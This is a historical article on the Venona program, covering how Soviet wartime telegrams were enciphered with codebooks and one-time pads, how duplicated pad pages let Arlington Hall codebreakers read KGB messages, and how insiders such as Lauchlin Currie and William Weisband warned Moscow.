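# The Venona decryption program and its compromise by Soviet insiders

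## Soviet wartime telegrams and how they were enciphered

Venona was an American and British program to read secret Soviet telegrams, most of them sent during the Second World War. The US Army started the work on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking centre in northern Virginia. The National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the Army's codebreaking in 1952, ended the program on 1 October 1980. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of documents published jointly by the NSA and the CIA, reports that the codebreakers read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams dated between 1940 and 1948. Many of the telegrams came from Soviet intelligence officers in the United States. The messages led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave Moscow secrets of the atomic bomb, to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in New York, and to the British diplomat Donald Maclean. Moscow learned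 of the program in its early years from William Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall, and from Kim Philby of British intelligence.

Historians call the whole program "Venona", although that was the last of its code names and dates only from the 1960s, after JADE, BRIDE and DRUG. They also use "KGB" for the Soviet civilian intelligence service of the 1940s, which went through several names in that decade and became the KGB in 1954. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, had a separate naval branch.

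Arlington Hall, a former girls' school that the Army had bought, was used during the war for signals intelligence, the interception and reading of communications to obtain information. Its main target was Japan. The Army agency there hired 4,067 civilians in 1943, many of them schoolteachers, according to an internal history by NSA (1995). Its British counterpart, now called GCHQ, had broken Germany's Enigma cipher machine and showed the Americans its methods in 1943. But the two sides told each other almost nothing about their work on Soviet messages until 1945.

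### How the telegrams reached the codebreakers

KGB and GRU officers abroad sent bulky material, including most of the documents their agents supplied, to Moscow by diplomatic pouch. The New York officers reported in one telegram that fifty-six rolls of film from a single agent were about to leave by courier. Some Soviet missions also had hidden radio transmitters, apparently for emergencies. Important messages went by cable. The Soviet Union had no international network of its own then, so its clerks gave their enciphered telegrams to commercial companies such as Western Union and RCA.

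The Army had been collecting this traffic since 1939 without trying to read it. Army radio stations, chiefly the one at Fort Sam Houston in Texas, copied telegrams from commercial circuits. In January 1940 David Sarnoff, the head of RCA and a reserve officer in the Army's Signal Corps, agreed to host an Army officer, Earle Cook, for six months, supposedly to study the business. Cook later recalled that "all of this nonsense was a cover". RCA provided a secure room and a camera, and the Army photographed the diplomatic telegrams that passed through the office. The photographs gave a perfect text, which radio interception often did not.

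American entry into the war made such arrangements unnecessary, at least formally. Under the censorship rule described in *VENONA*, by the NSA historian Hatch (2022), the companies had to hand over two copies of every telegram to or from a foreign country. If the text was in cipher, the censors forwarded one copy to the Army. The oldest censorship copies of KGB telegrams in the NSA's files date from 16 December 1941.

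The files have large gaps from the end of January 1942 until the middle of May, and for shorter periods later that year. Hundreds of KGB and GRU telegrams are missing as a result. NSA's historians think that the Army had cut back its own interception and photography because censorship seemed the more reliable source, so nobody was collecting telegrams when the censors' copies stopped. By late 1942, coverage of the lines between the United States and Moscow was nearly complete.

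Britain kept far less of this traffic. The British government let the Soviet embassy set up its own radio links to Moscow, and copying those messages took intercept operators who were needed more for the war against Germany. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain wound down most of its work on Soviet ciphers. John Tiltman, one of its most senior codebreakers, ordered the stored diplomatic messages destroyed because GCHQ believed, sensibly given what it knew, that the cipher could not be broken. "We had a room full of it," Tiltman said in 1979. The date of his order is unclear.

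### Five users behind two addresses

From the outside, the telegrams fell into only two classes. Some bore the address of the trade ministry in Moscow. The rest bore that of the foreign ministry, or of an embassy or consulate at the other end. A KGB officer's report on an agent therefore looked much like a consul's report on a visa. Sorting by fine differences in the messages, the analysts eventually separated five systems, which NSA's public history lists in order of volume:

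1. Trade representatives, mainly the Amtorg Trading Corporation and the Soviet Government Purchasing Commission. They reported on the war supplies that the United States was sending under the Lend-Lease program.
2. Diplomats, on ordinary embassy and consular business.
3. The KGB.
4. The GRU.
5. The naval branch of the GRU.

Trade messages made up almost three quarters of the Soviet traffic that Arlington Hall had at the start of 1943. They listed parts, shipments and dates, most of which the American government already knew because it had supplied the goods. The intelligence services accounted for a small share of the traffic, but the KGB's New York office alone sent Moscow nearly 1,300 telegrams in 1942. The Trade telegrams still mattered to the codebreakers because of the way Moscow made its cipher pads.

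### Codebook and additive

A Soviet clerk protected a telegram in two stages. The clerk began with a codebook, which gave a number for each word or common phrase. Each of the five users had its own codebook. The KGB's book of 1943 to 1945 had room for 10,000 entries, one for every four-digit number. In an example from NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of the internal history, the group 0950 stands for "battleship".

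A codebook alone gives only modest protection. Each word keeps the same number for as long as the book is in use, and the KGB changed its books only every few years. How often a number appears gives clues to its meaning, as does its position, such as at the start of a message or on either side of a quotation. With enough messages, a patient linguist can work out the meanings of the code groups without seeing the book, a process codebreakers call bookbreaking. It is harder with a "two-part" book, in which the numbers do not follow alphabetical order, because the size of a number gives no hint of the word's first letters. The KGB book in use until late 1943 was a two-part book.

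The second stage hid the code groups. The clerk took a pad of pages printed with random digits, known as additive or key, and added these to the digits of the code groups one at a time, without carrying. If the code group was 3841 and the next four digits on the pad were 7956, the clerk added 3 and 7 to get 10 and wrote 0, then added 8 and 9 to get 17 and wrote 7. The last two sums were 9 and 7, so the result was 0797. The clerk in Moscow had an identical page and subtracted 7956 from 0797 digit by digit, without borrowing, to get back 3841.

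The real procedure had one more wrinkle. Code groups had four digits, but the pads came in groups of five, so the clerk ran the code digits together and cut them again into fives before adding. Here is a short invented message of five code groups:

| Stage | Digits |
|---|---|
| Code groups from the book | 3841 0950 2267 5108 4413 |
| The same digits in fives | 38410 95022 67510 84413 |
| Additive from the pad | 79562 04817 33906 51274 |
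| Sum without carrying, as sent | 07972 99839 90416 35687 |

Each pad page held 60 five-digit groups, or 300 digits, enough to encipher 75 code groups. Clerks used the pages in order, always starting at the upper left corner, and continued onto the next page for longer telegrams. Each message included the number of its starting page, lightly disguised, so that the receiving clerk could find the matching page. Fresh pads reached the missions in sealed packets by diplomatic pouch. The rules forbade clerks to use a page for a second message, hence the name "one-time pad".

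Moscow relied on the pads for security far more than on the codebooks. In June 1941 Finnish troops found a partly burned KGB codebook in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo, in the far north of Finland. Benson and Warner recount that later that year a Soviet spy in Berlin told Moscow that Finland had given Germany a Soviet codebook, which codebreakers there were trying to use. The KGB kept using the compromised book until late 1943, which would have done no harm if the pads had been sound.

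### Why a pad used once cannot be broken

Take the enciphered group 0797 again, and give the codebreaker a stolen copy of the codebook. The codebreaker does not know the additive, so it is natural to try some:

| If the additive was | the code group was |
|---|---|
| 7956 | 3841 |
| 0847 | 0950 ("battleship") |
| 4677 | 6120 |

The table could run to 10,000 lines. For every code group in the book, exactly one additive turns it into 0797. If the digits on the pad are truly random, each of those additives is equally likely, so seeing 0797 doesn't make any line more likely than another.

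The same point can be put as a short proof. Write $m$ for the code group, $k$ for the additive and $c$ for the group sent, so that $c = m + k$, digit by digit without carrying. Whatever $m$ is, the chance that the pad supplies the one $k$ that yields a given $c$ is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of seeing $c$ is therefore also 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid m)\,P(m)}{P(c)} = P(m).$$

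Intercepting a telegram does not change the probability of each possible code group. Someone who thought "battleship" a likely word before the interception should think it exactly as likely afterwards. The same is true of a whole telegram of $n$ digits, which has $10^n$ possible additives instead of 10,000, so every message of that length remains possible. More computing power does not help, because a machine that tried every additive would print every possible telegram of that length and could not identify the true one.

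An eavesdropper still learns the telegram's length, its date and the address on the outside. The proof also requires that the digits be random, that both copies of the pad stay secret, and that no page be used twice. Arlington Hall had some reason for hope because American codebreakers had already broken one German diplomatic system that used one-time pads.

Using the same page a second time immediately weakens the encipherment. Suppose that another clerk enciphers 0950 with the same additive, 7956, and sends 7806. A codebreaker who has both telegrams subtracts the second enciphered group from the first, again without borrowing, and 0797 minus 7806 gives 3991. The original code groups, 3841 and 0950, also differ by 3991, because the subtraction cancels the additive. The codebreaker still knows neither code group, but a guess at one now determines the other, and a wrong guess will often produce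 an implausible partner. Two messages that share additive in this way are "in depth". A depth of two is the smallest possible, and many codebreakers of the time thought it too little to work with.

### The pages printed twice

The best account of the error comes from Cecil Phillips, who joined Arlington Hall's Soviet section on 1 May 1944 and helped break into the KGB's cipher. In a page written for the volume by Benson and Warner, Phillips blames the makers of the pads. For a few months in early 1942, the KGB's cryptographic centre in the Soviet Union printed a second copy of the digits on "more than 35,000 pages" and bound those copies into other pads. Phillips rules out a faulty source of random numbers and clerks reusing pages against the rules, either of which would have left similar traces. The clerks followed their instructions and did not know that some of their pages had been duplicated.

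The number, usually rounded to "about 35,000" pages, has become standard. Phillips does not explain there how it was derived, but as a former member of the team, Phillips was well placed to estimate it. Early results also fit a large figure. By 1944 Arlington Hall had matched several thousand reused pages and had found none used a third time. At 75 code groups per page, 35,000 pages would cover about 2.6 million code groups.

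The duplicates were hard to find because Centre staff had bound them into separate pads. In about half of the matches that Arlington Hall first found, the two copies had different page numbers. One copy of a page might go to a trade office in one city and the other to a trade office elsewhere or to a different service. Hundreds of pages in KGB pads had duplicates in Trade pads, so routine trade messages, such as lists of Lend-Lease parts, put spies' reports at risk of being read. Missions also used up their pads at different speeds, so a long time could pass between the two uses of a page. Finding the duplicates required comparing messages across users, cities and years, which Arlington Hall began doing with punched-card machines in 1943.

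The centre's reason for printing duplicate sheets is a matter of conjecture. The usual explanation is that the German army was advancing on Moscow, demand for pads was rising, and someone met a quota by printing sheets twice. The Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA overview, presents this as fact and adds that the Soviets deliberately sent the duplicates to widely separated users to lessen the risk. Hatch qualifies the explanation with "probably". Phillips, who knew the material best of the three, mentions the great strain of those months but calls the reason unknown. None of them cites a Soviet record.

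The dates make the explanation plausible but don't prove it. German troops came closest to Moscow in early December 1941, and the Soviet counter-offensive drove them back that winter, so the double printing fell just after the worst weeks. Shortages could easily have lasted that long, and Soviet diplomatic communications were growing fast. Either a deliberate attempt at concealment or workers collating loose sheets from two identical stacks would explain why the duplicate pages were scattered.

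The duplicate pages began to appear in telegrams in mid-1942. Most were gone by the end of 1944, though one circuit was still using them in June 1948. The share of telegrams that codebreakers eventually read partly follows this pattern. For messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, NSA puts the share at 1.8 percent for 1942, 15 percent for 1943 and 49 percent for 1944. Codebook changes and the number of available messages also affected these figures, but NSA attributes the low 1942 figure to the scarcity of duplicate pages in that year's traffic.

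The readable text of a telegram could break off in the middle, where the clerk had moved from a duplicated pad page to a unique one. The published translations mark such passages "unrecoverable". The pad had worked as intended there, and codebreakers could not read those passages despite 37 years of effort.

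## 1943 to 1946: breaking into the messages

On 1 February 1943, Arlington Hall assigned two newcomers, Gene Grabeel and Leonard Zubko, to the Soviet telegrams. Grabeel had been teaching school in Virginia until December, and Zubko was an infantry lieutenant whose parents came from Ukraine. They began by sorting several filing cabinets of old telegrams by date and route. Frank Rowlett, a senior codebreaker, told them to keep the work secret from their colleagues and gave them no other instructions.

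No known document explains why the Army began when it did. The NSA's internal history, which Benson (1995) wrote with help from Cecil Phillips, suggests that Japanese messages prompted the work. Japan's military attachés in Europe exchanged codebreaking results with Finland and Germany, and Arlington Hall could read the attachés' cipher. On 29 January, three days before Grabeel and Zubko started, Arlington Hall translated a circular in which Tokyo described at least five Soviet systems. Japan had not solved the diplomatic systems, but the circular explained that the last two digits of the first group in a trade telegram gave the page of the additive. Zubko saw the same pattern in the telegrams, where those digits ran from 01 to 50.

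The project lasted less than two months. Grabeel came to work one morning in March and learned that it had ended. Zubko left Arlington Hall in a hurry and never knew why. William Smith, who later ran the Soviet section, told Phillips that Zubko had become too friendly with Geoffrey Stevens, the British liaison officer. The United States was hiding its Soviet work from Britain at the time, yet Grabeel and Zubko had been assigned to Stevens's office, where they whispered to each other. Smith's explanation is plausible, but it is second-hand and no record confirms it.

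Around April the work resumed under Ferdinand Coudert, a lieutenant who had studied Slavic languages at Harvard. Grabeel showed him what she and Zubko had done. Most of the new staff were women, and several had been teachers. Carrie Berry's starting pay of $1,800 a year, plus a bonus for Saturdays, was double what she had earned at a high school in Dawson, Texas. By late summer the unit was receiving about 2,500 telegrams a week. A staff survey praised the unit's efficiency but called the work so far "negative in results" and recommended sending it experts.

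### The search of 10,000 trade telegrams

Richard Hallock, a lieutenant who had studied cuneiform writing at the University of Chicago before the war, was one of the experts who came that autumn. He looked for additive that Soviet clerks had used twice. Arlington Hall's machine section punched the first and last five groups of about 10,000 trade telegrams onto cards and ran them through its sorting machines. Coudert reported on 8 October 1943 that the runs were complete. A week later, another report described "unmistakable depth for pairs of messages". The search had produced seven long matches.

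If two clerks write the same opening words and use the same additive, their telegrams begin with identical digits. A few matching digits could easily be coincidence, because 10,000 telegrams make about 50 million pairs, and about 500 of those would share a five-digit group in any given position by chance. Two groups in a row have 10 billion possible combinations, so only about one such search in 200 would find even one accidental match in that position. Seven long matches therefore meant that the Soviet clerks had used some additive more than once.

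Two other codebreakers, Frank Lewis and Karl Elmquist, then examined the telegrams sent just before and after the matching ones. Many of these were in depth too. Clerks used their pages in order, so one match helped locate the next. This second step could find a reused page even when the two messages began with different words, which the opening-group search could not do.

The participants disagreed about who deserved the credit. Grabeel remembered Lewis finding the first matches, but Berry and Elmquist also had claims. Phillips later pieced the story together from documents and conversations with colleagues. In his account, Hallock probably started the search, and Lewis and Elmquist made its results far more useful. NSA's published chronology also divides the credit between Hallock and Lewis.

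The codebreakers were also lucky that nearly all the telegrams in the sample came from the Washington trade circuit in 1942 and the first part of 1943. Phillips thought the same search of telegrams from the following twelve months would have found nothing.

### Working with a depth of two

Hallock spent the winter looking for additive that clerks had used three or more times but found none. An attack that ended in March 1944 also failed, so the codebreakers would have to work with only two messages at a time.

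In the earlier invented example, a clerk enciphered 3841 with the additive 7956 and sent 0797. Suppose a trade clerk has a duplicate of the page containing that additive and uses the same additive to encipher the code group 2210.

| | First telegram | Second telegram | First minus second, without borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code group | 3841 | 2210 | 1631 |
| Additive | 7956 | 7956 | 0000 |
| Group sent | 0797 | 9166 | 1631 |

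A codebreaker sees only the bottom row. As before, subtraction cancels the additive, but the difference of 1631 fits 10,000 possible pairs of code groups, one for each group that the trade clerk might have written. Someone who knew the 500 most common groups in each codebook could narrow these to the pairs with a common group on both sides, of which there would be about 25 (500 × 500 ÷ 10,000), and the words before and after might decide between them. But in 1944 Arlington Hall had no such list for the KGB's codebook and did not even know that some of the telegrams came from the KGB.

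The codebreakers solved this by first making sure of the trade message. A codebreaker who knows that the trade group is 2210 can subtract it from 9166 to recover the additive, 7956. Subtracting 7956 from 0797 then removes the encipherment and gives 3841, the group that the other clerk took from the codebook, though its meaning is still unknown.

### Predicting how trade messages began

The trade clerks' habits made some of their text predictable. They split long reports into parts of about four pad pages each. The first clue to how those parts began came from each telegram's opening group, the indicator, which identified the pad page for Moscow to use. The clerk had copied its first two digits from the pad, though Japanese codebreakers thought they gave the length of the message. Subtracting those digits from the right place in the text exposed two digits of the underlying code in every telegram.

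In the later parts of long reports, these two digits stayed at 01 for a long run of messages and then changed to 02, like the leading digits of a counter. Genevieve Feinstein, a senior codebreaker, correctly suggested that each part began by referring to the one before it. The clerk was encoding the previous telegram's serial number, which anyone could read on its outside. Arlington Hall could now predict the first four code groups of such a message with near certainty.

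At about the same time, the team found that the code groups for numbers had a built-in check against errors. This regularity let them work out the form of all 1,000 number groups almost at once. They subtracted their predicted openings from the enciphered text to calculate the additive at the top of one pad page after another. Clerks punched the results onto cards and made an index, which the section called the Hypothetical Additive Bank.

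### November 1944: the break into the KGB system

KGB telegrams had their own indicator, which until the spring of 1944 was a lightly disguised page number. On 25 April Moscow ordered its stations to use a new method from 1 May. The clerk was to copy the first five-digit group of the pad page into the start of the telegram, undisguised, and begin enciphering with the second. In the earlier example, the page began 79562 04817 33906. Under the new rule a clerk would send 79562 unchanged and add 04817 to the first five digits of code. The receiving clerk only had to find the page that began with 79562. After the last enciphered group, the sending clerk copied out the next unused group from the pad, also undisguised.

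The analysts at Arlington Hall did not know about the new rule, and for about six months none of them could explain the indicator. Berry and others tried the usual method of subtracting one group of the message from another. In the early autumn Phillips and Lucille Campbell took up the problem part-time. Phillips, who was 19 and had left the University of North Carolina after two years, had joined the section on the day the new rule took effect.

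Phillips and Campbell counted how often each digit appeared in the indicator groups. When Feinstein looked at their counts in mid-November, she remembered that Hallock had found a slight unevenness in the digits of the additive already recovered, though this had not revealed how Moscow generated them. She recognised the same unevenness in the KGB indicators. She reasoned that if the indicators were bare additive, some of them should already be in the index of trade pages.

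Katurah McDonald and two clerks looked them up in the index. A single match would have been weak evidence, because if the index held 5,000 pages, for example, about one random five-digit group in twenty would match by chance. But the trade page also supplied the additive that followed, so the team could remove it from the start of the KGB telegram and read the code groups underneath. The same code groups appeared at the start of one New York telegram after another, as stock opening phrases would. Within a few days the team had found several hundred reused pages.

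Phillips later called the new indicator the KGB's second most valuable gift to the codebreakers, after the duplicate pages. Benson considers the November discovery the most important codebreaking step in the program. The date is based partly on Phillips's memory. Gardner's notes date the break to February 1945, but the papers that Phillips reviewed supported November, and Benson adopted the earlier date.

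The break did not yet let anyone read a KGB message. At the end of 1944 the section had about 150,000 Soviet diplomatic and trade telegrams and had found reused additive in roughly one in ten, but it had read none of them. A predicted opening exposed only the first few groups of the message enciphered with the other copy of the page, which was not enough to read it.

Samuel Chew, a former professor of English who joined the section in April 1945, worked out the pattern in the trade reports, which listed goods and quantities in a regular order, with totals that served as checks. The section called this pattern the "item cycle", and Chew could often use it to predict what came next deep inside a message. Each correct prediction revealed more additive, which the section used to strip the encipherment from more of the KGB text. The New York KGB telegrams happened to share pages mainly with trade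 messages from Washington, which were the most repetitive.

That July, Phillips explained another set of matches, from early 1942. When a trade message needed a second pad page, the clerk had reused the first one with its digits in reverse order. About 4,000 pages were reused this way. None carried spy messages, but they gave the section more text for working out the trade codebook.

### Gardner and the KGB codebook

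Removing the additive left strings of four-digit code groups. Marie Meyer was the first to work on their meanings, in 1945 and 1946. Meredith Gardner, who joined the section as the war ended, became its principal bookbreaker. He had taught languages at the University of Akron, studied Russian privately in the 1930s, and spent the war on German and Japanese codes.

The KGB had made the codebreakers' work easier by changing its codebook late in 1943. The new book was a "one-part" book, in which the numbers followed the alphabetical order of the words. In an English book of this kind, if 4100 meant "factory" and 4160 meant "film", then 4130 would have to mean something between them, such as "February" or "field". Each meaning a bookbreaker established therefore narrowed the choices for nearby numbers. The KGB's previous codebook was a two-part book, in which known meanings did not narrow the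 others in this way.

Names also helped the codebreakers read the messages, because no codebook contains every surname and clerks had to spell out the missing ones. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945, explained the GRU's method to Rowlett. The clerk used the code group 7810 to mean "begin spelling", took letters from a separate chart, in the Russian or the Roman alphabet, and finished with 91, meaning "end of spelling". The KGB's codebook also had a spelling table.

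A spelling table is a weak point once codebreakers have removed the additive. A codebook has thousands of entries, most of them rarely used, but a spelling table has only a few dozen, and the common letters recur often. Once a bookbreaker has found the groups for "spell" and "end spell", he can treat the text between them as a simple letter cipher. If he has most of the letters in a surname, he can usually fill in the rest, and each new letter helps with the next name.

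NSA dates Gardner's first results to the second half of 1946:

- On 31 July Gardner extracted a phrase from a telegram that the KGB's New York office had sent on 10 August 1944. Later work showed that it concerned secret KGB activity in Latin America.
- On 13 December Gardner read a message about the American presidential election campaign of 1944.
- On 20 December Gardner broke into a message, by then two years old, that listed leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb.

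Gardner was also the first to recognise that the system belonged to the KGB. Until then the section had taken it for an ordinary diplomatic one.

The 1995 history counts only one New York message as read before 1947, apparently because it defines "read" more strictly than the later chronology does. The early readings were certainly fragments. By early 1947 the section had identified about 2,600 code groups in the KGB's book but knew the Russian meanings of only 320, about 3 percent of the book. A list of scientists consists mostly of names, and spelled names depended least on the missing meanings. By the spring of 1949 the section had established 4,144 meanings, about half of those it would eventually recover.

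### Why some years were easier to read

The table lists the New York shares given earlier and a figure for Washington, alongside the two conditions that mattered most. NSA's figures include messages that were only partly read.

| KGB telegrams to Moscow | Share read | Codebook | Duplicate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8 percent | two-part | only from the middle of the year |
| New York, 1943 | 15 percent | two-part until late in the year | in use |
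| New York, 1944 | 49 percent | one-part | in use, mostly gone by the end |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5 percent | one-part | few left |

The spread of duplicate pages can explain why the share of messages decrypted rose about eightfold between 1942 and 1943. The codebook does not account for the rise, because the KGB used the same two-part book throughout 1942 and for most of 1943. The share collapsed in 1945, when clerks had nearly run out of duplicates but were still using the easier one-part book, so the codebook did not cause that fall either. This second comparison is less exact because the 1945 figure is for a different office.

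Between 1943 and 1944, a one-part codebook and an indicator that revealed the start of the page replaced a harder codebook and a harder indicator. Because both changed in the same period, the figures alone can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

The section needed the duplicate pages to get at the code groups at all. The codebook then affected how quickly it could turn those groups into words.

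### Did captured codebooks help?

Benson denies that any captured KGB or GRU codebook contributed to the original breaks or to any decryption before 1953, though several well-known accounts credit one. David Martin's *Wilderness of Mirrors* (1980) described American codebreakers working from the charred remains of a Soviet codebook found on a battlefield in Finland. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner from 1948, remembered Gardner describing a book with a bullet hole in it that came from a battlefield. Peter Wright, a retired British Security Service officer, wrote in *Spycatcher* (1987) that a burned codebook had given Gardner the groups for "spell" and "end spell".

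In Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* (2026), the historian Antony Percy reviews these accounts and finds the official histories unreliable. Percy suspects that some insiders deliberately distorted the facts, and complains that the British and American agencies still keep the decryption methods secret. Percy also thinks that Martin may have merged two stories, since the burned book came from a consulate and the one with the supposed bullet hole came from a battlefield.

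The burned book's route is fairly clear. Copies went from the consulate at Petsamo to Germany and later to Sweden. In the last days of the war in Europe, an Anglo-American team under Paul Neff reached a castle at Burgscheidungen in Saxony, where the German Foreign Office had kept a codebreaking centre. The area was about to pass to Soviet control. The team removed the contents of 73 steel filing cabinets, including a photocopy of the Petsamo book. In June another officer, Oliver Kirby, found a copy of a Soviet consular codebook near Flensburg.

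Hallock's search found reused additive in October 1943, and the section broke the KGB indicator in November 1944. Neff's team did not reach the castle until 27 April 1945, so nothing it found there could have led to either breakthrough. American intelligence officers in Stockholm bought Soviet code material from Finns late in 1944, and the US government returned it to Moscow. But Benson found no record that any of it reached the Army, and the codebreakers interviewed for the history did not remember any such material.

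Captured material did give the Americans some second-hand help, so the official denial is too sweeping if it means there was none at all. The Japanese messages that guided Zubko in 1943 also contained parts of Soviet military codebooks that Finland and Germany had captured. Benson and Warner note that the messages showed how Finnish codebreakers sorted Soviet diplomatic telegrams they could not read. This help did not include the KGB's codebook, but it saved the Americans some work at the start.

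Gardner also had a captured codebook, KOD 14, used by the Soviet security troops who guarded areas behind the front. He studied it to learn what vocabulary a Soviet codebook might contain and how its makers arranged it. The Finns had seized it during fighting in Karelia, so Lamphere's "battlefield" was correct for this book. Gardner later explained that the "bullet hole" was only a mark that looked like one. Benson, who had seen only a photocopy, thought it was probably an ink blot.

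The burned KGB codebook may have helped the codebreakers before 1953. In March 1949 Gardner and a British colleague, Philip Howse, noticed that one of the captured photocopies looked like a KGB code. Fire had destroyed all but the letters "DA" of its title, *Pobjeda* ("victory"). The surviving pages had entries such as "Personal to Viktor", the cover name of the KGB's head of foreign intelligence. Benson concedes that the book must have helped Gardner's team with vocabulary, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no KGB codebook aided their work before 1953.

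A different problem with Wright's version is that the Petsamo book was not the codebook used for the 1944 telegrams Gardner was reading in 1946. Gardner could not simply have looked up their "spell" groups in it, although it could have shown him that such groups existed and how clerks used them. Gouzenko had explained the same practice at the GRU in 1945. The evidence therefore supports the limited conclusion that captured books made the bookbreaking easier, but that the codebreakers removed the additive by their own analysis and reconstructed the 1944 codebook without a copy of it.

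The burned book became much more important in December 1953, when Chew and Phillips broke into the older KGB system, the two-part system of 1942 and 1943 that had resisted all earlier attacks. They could now remove the additive from some of its telegrams and use the surviving part of the codebook to read them. About half the book had burned, so bookbreakers still had to fill the gaps. A British working paper of February 1954 finally identified the photocopied book as the KGB's and stated that all knowledge of the code had so far come from it.

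### When Britain joined

Accounts of British participation give dates from 1945 to 1948, largely because they refer to different events. The wartime secrecy ended in August 1945. Arlington Hall authorised John Seaman, its representative at GCHQ, to propose a full exchange on Soviet ciphers, and on 15 August the head of GCHQ, Edward Travis, agreed to cooperation that would be "complete, though informal". The arrangement was soon code-named BOURBON, a name later used for the attack on current Soviet communications. At this stage the exchange also covered the diplomatic telegrams, but Britain could contribute little to that part of the work because it had only three or four months' worth of them.

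From the beginning of 1946, Britain and the United States planned to exchange all their translations. When Gardner began to read the KGB messages, the Americans again tried to keep the results to themselves. The restriction was brief and, in Benson's judgement, probably not very effective. Howse, whom GCHQ had sent to Arlington Hall, worked in the same small group as Gardner and in 1947 was already sending extracts from the translations home. Early in 1948, roughly when NSA says the British joined the effort, the Americans began officially releasing New York telegrams that seemed to concern Britain.

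Britain was a partner in the study of Soviet diplomatic ciphers from 1945, but it gained regular access to the KGB messages only in 1947 and 1948. Nigel West's *A Matter of Trust* (1982) says the early success was mainly British and the Americans duplicated it, an account that Coldspur calls garbled. The American records suggest the opposite. GCHQ did not start its own work on the KGB telegrams until March 1949, when it assigned four people to the messages between Canberra and Moscow. Hugh Alexander, who announced the new team to GCHQ's liaison officer in Washington, wrote that it would need far more staff and experience to match the Americans.

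## 1944 to 1950: early warnings to Moscow and William Weisband

Moscow probably first heard about the American work on its ciphers in the spring of 1944, two years before Gardner read any part of a KGB telegram. The evidence comes from Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier between the KGB and a network of its agents in Washington. In November 1945 she gave the FBI a 107-page statement about Soviet espionage, in which she recalled that Lauchlin Currie, an economist who worked for President Roosevelt, had told one of the agents that the United States was close to breaking the Soviet code.

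The agent was George Silverman, who worked for the Air Staff at the Pentagon. When Bentley passed the news on, her KGB superior wondered whether it was a trap and told the network to find out which code the Americans were about to break. The network tried for a while but could not find out.

In 1947 Currie told the FBI that he might have heard of such codebreaking and would have seen no harm in mentioning it to Silverman, but did not recall doing so. In 1952 he told a grand jury that he had never discussed it with anyone. The FBI found a senior official who remembered Currie confiding that he had "tipped off" the Russians because he thought it wrong to break an ally's code. Another acquaintance had a similar but vaguer memory. In NSA's internal history, Benson calls Bentley's account short on detail and notes that no decrypted telegram mentions the episode. But Venona confirmed much else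 that Bentley told the FBI, and the official's account was independent of hers, so Currie probably did say something of the kind.

If so, Currie exaggerated. Arlington Hall was attacking Soviet diplomatic messages that spring but could not read them, and nobody close to the work would have predicted a quick success. Benson suggests that Currie had heard of some minor Soviet military and police messages that the Americans could read, or had assumed that codebreakers who had broken German and Japanese codes would soon break Soviet ones too. He could have told Moscow that the Americans were trying, but not which system was at risk or that some pad pages had duplicates.

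Moscow ordered the KGB's change of indicator on 25 April 1944, giving its stations less than a week's notice. Benson suspects a connection with Currie's tip because of the haste, but Bentley dated the tip only to "spring", so it may have come after the order. The change did nothing for security, and Benson speculates that the KGB's cryptographers may just have wanted to show Lavrenty Beria, the head of Soviet security, that they had done something. Clerks went on using the duplicate pages, so even if Moscow was reacting to a warning, it had not found the real weakness.

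Frank Rowlett also recalled that in 1944 Colonel Carter Clarke, who controlled the Army's signals intelligence policy, came to Arlington Hall with an order to stop work on Soviet diplomatic messages. Clarke said the order came from the White House, specifically from Eleanor Roosevelt, and told the codebreakers to ignore it. Currie had easy access to the White House and could have been behind the order, but this is a guess based on a recollection Rowlett gave decades later.

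Moscow received firmer evidence of American interest in its codes early in 1945. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, had bought the Soviet code material in Stockholm. On 27 December 1944 Edward Stettinius, the Secretary of State, sent Roosevelt a memorandum headed "Soviet Codes", which appears in CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage*. The American government handed the material to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, on 15 February 1945. Coldspur cites the historian Bradley Smith, who thought returning it virtually guaranteed a change of Soviet codes.

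Moscow learned from the return that Finland had captured some of its code material and that American intelligence had been willing to pay for it. This was a warning about codebooks, but nothing in the returned material would have weakened the KGB's trust in its one-time pads. As the Petsamo case had shown, the KGB relied on the pads to protect its messages even when an enemy had the codebook.

Bentley's statement was also a warning to Washington, because it meant that the KGB had known of the codebreaking for more than a year. The FBI had little basis for judging it, because the Army did not tell the Bureau about its success with KGB telegrams until 1947. When the FBI asked NSA for help in 1953, NSA suggested that a naval officer might have shown Soviet decrypts to Roosevelt, then could not identify the officer. Benson calls this lead "preposterous" and thinks NSA could easily have told the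 FBI what Arlington Hall was doing in 1944.

### A courier in New York and Los Angeles

By the time Gromyko received the code material, William Weisband, a KGB agent, was working in Arlington Hall's Russian section. Benson pieced together Weisband's career in 1995 from incomplete Army, FBI and NSA records. He and John Schindler, another NSA analyst, later reopened the case using information from KGB archives. Their 2003 paper is now available from Top Secret Umbra as *LINK*, Weisband's cover name. Raymond Batvinis, a retired FBI agent, published a biography, *Agent Link*, in 2024. On his website, FBI Studies, he describes waiting sixteen years for NSA to send him nearly 1,000 pages of its file. Hayden Peake reviewed the biography for a CIA journal, and Batvinis (2025) reprinted the review in *Review of “Agent Link” in Studies in Intelligence*.

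Historians disagree about where Weisband was born. His personnel forms said he was born in Alexandria, Egypt, on 28 August 1908 to Russian Jewish parents, and Benson accepted this in 1995. By 2003 Benson and Schindler had concluded that he was born in Russia, and they consider his claim of an Egyptian birth the most serious of his lies to the Army. According to Peake, Batvinis accepts the birthplace given in the files but adds that Weisband claimed later in life to have been born in Russia. Weisband's own statements are weak evidence for either birthplace.

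According to Batvinis, the family reached New York in 1925, though some records date Weisband's arrival to 1929. He worked in hotels, including about six years at the Waldorf Astoria. Benson and Schindler use KGB archives to date his recruitment to 1934 but do not know how it happened. Peake, summarising Batvinis, stresses Weisband's expensive tastes and need for money. Benson and Schindler think his politics and background probably also played a part.

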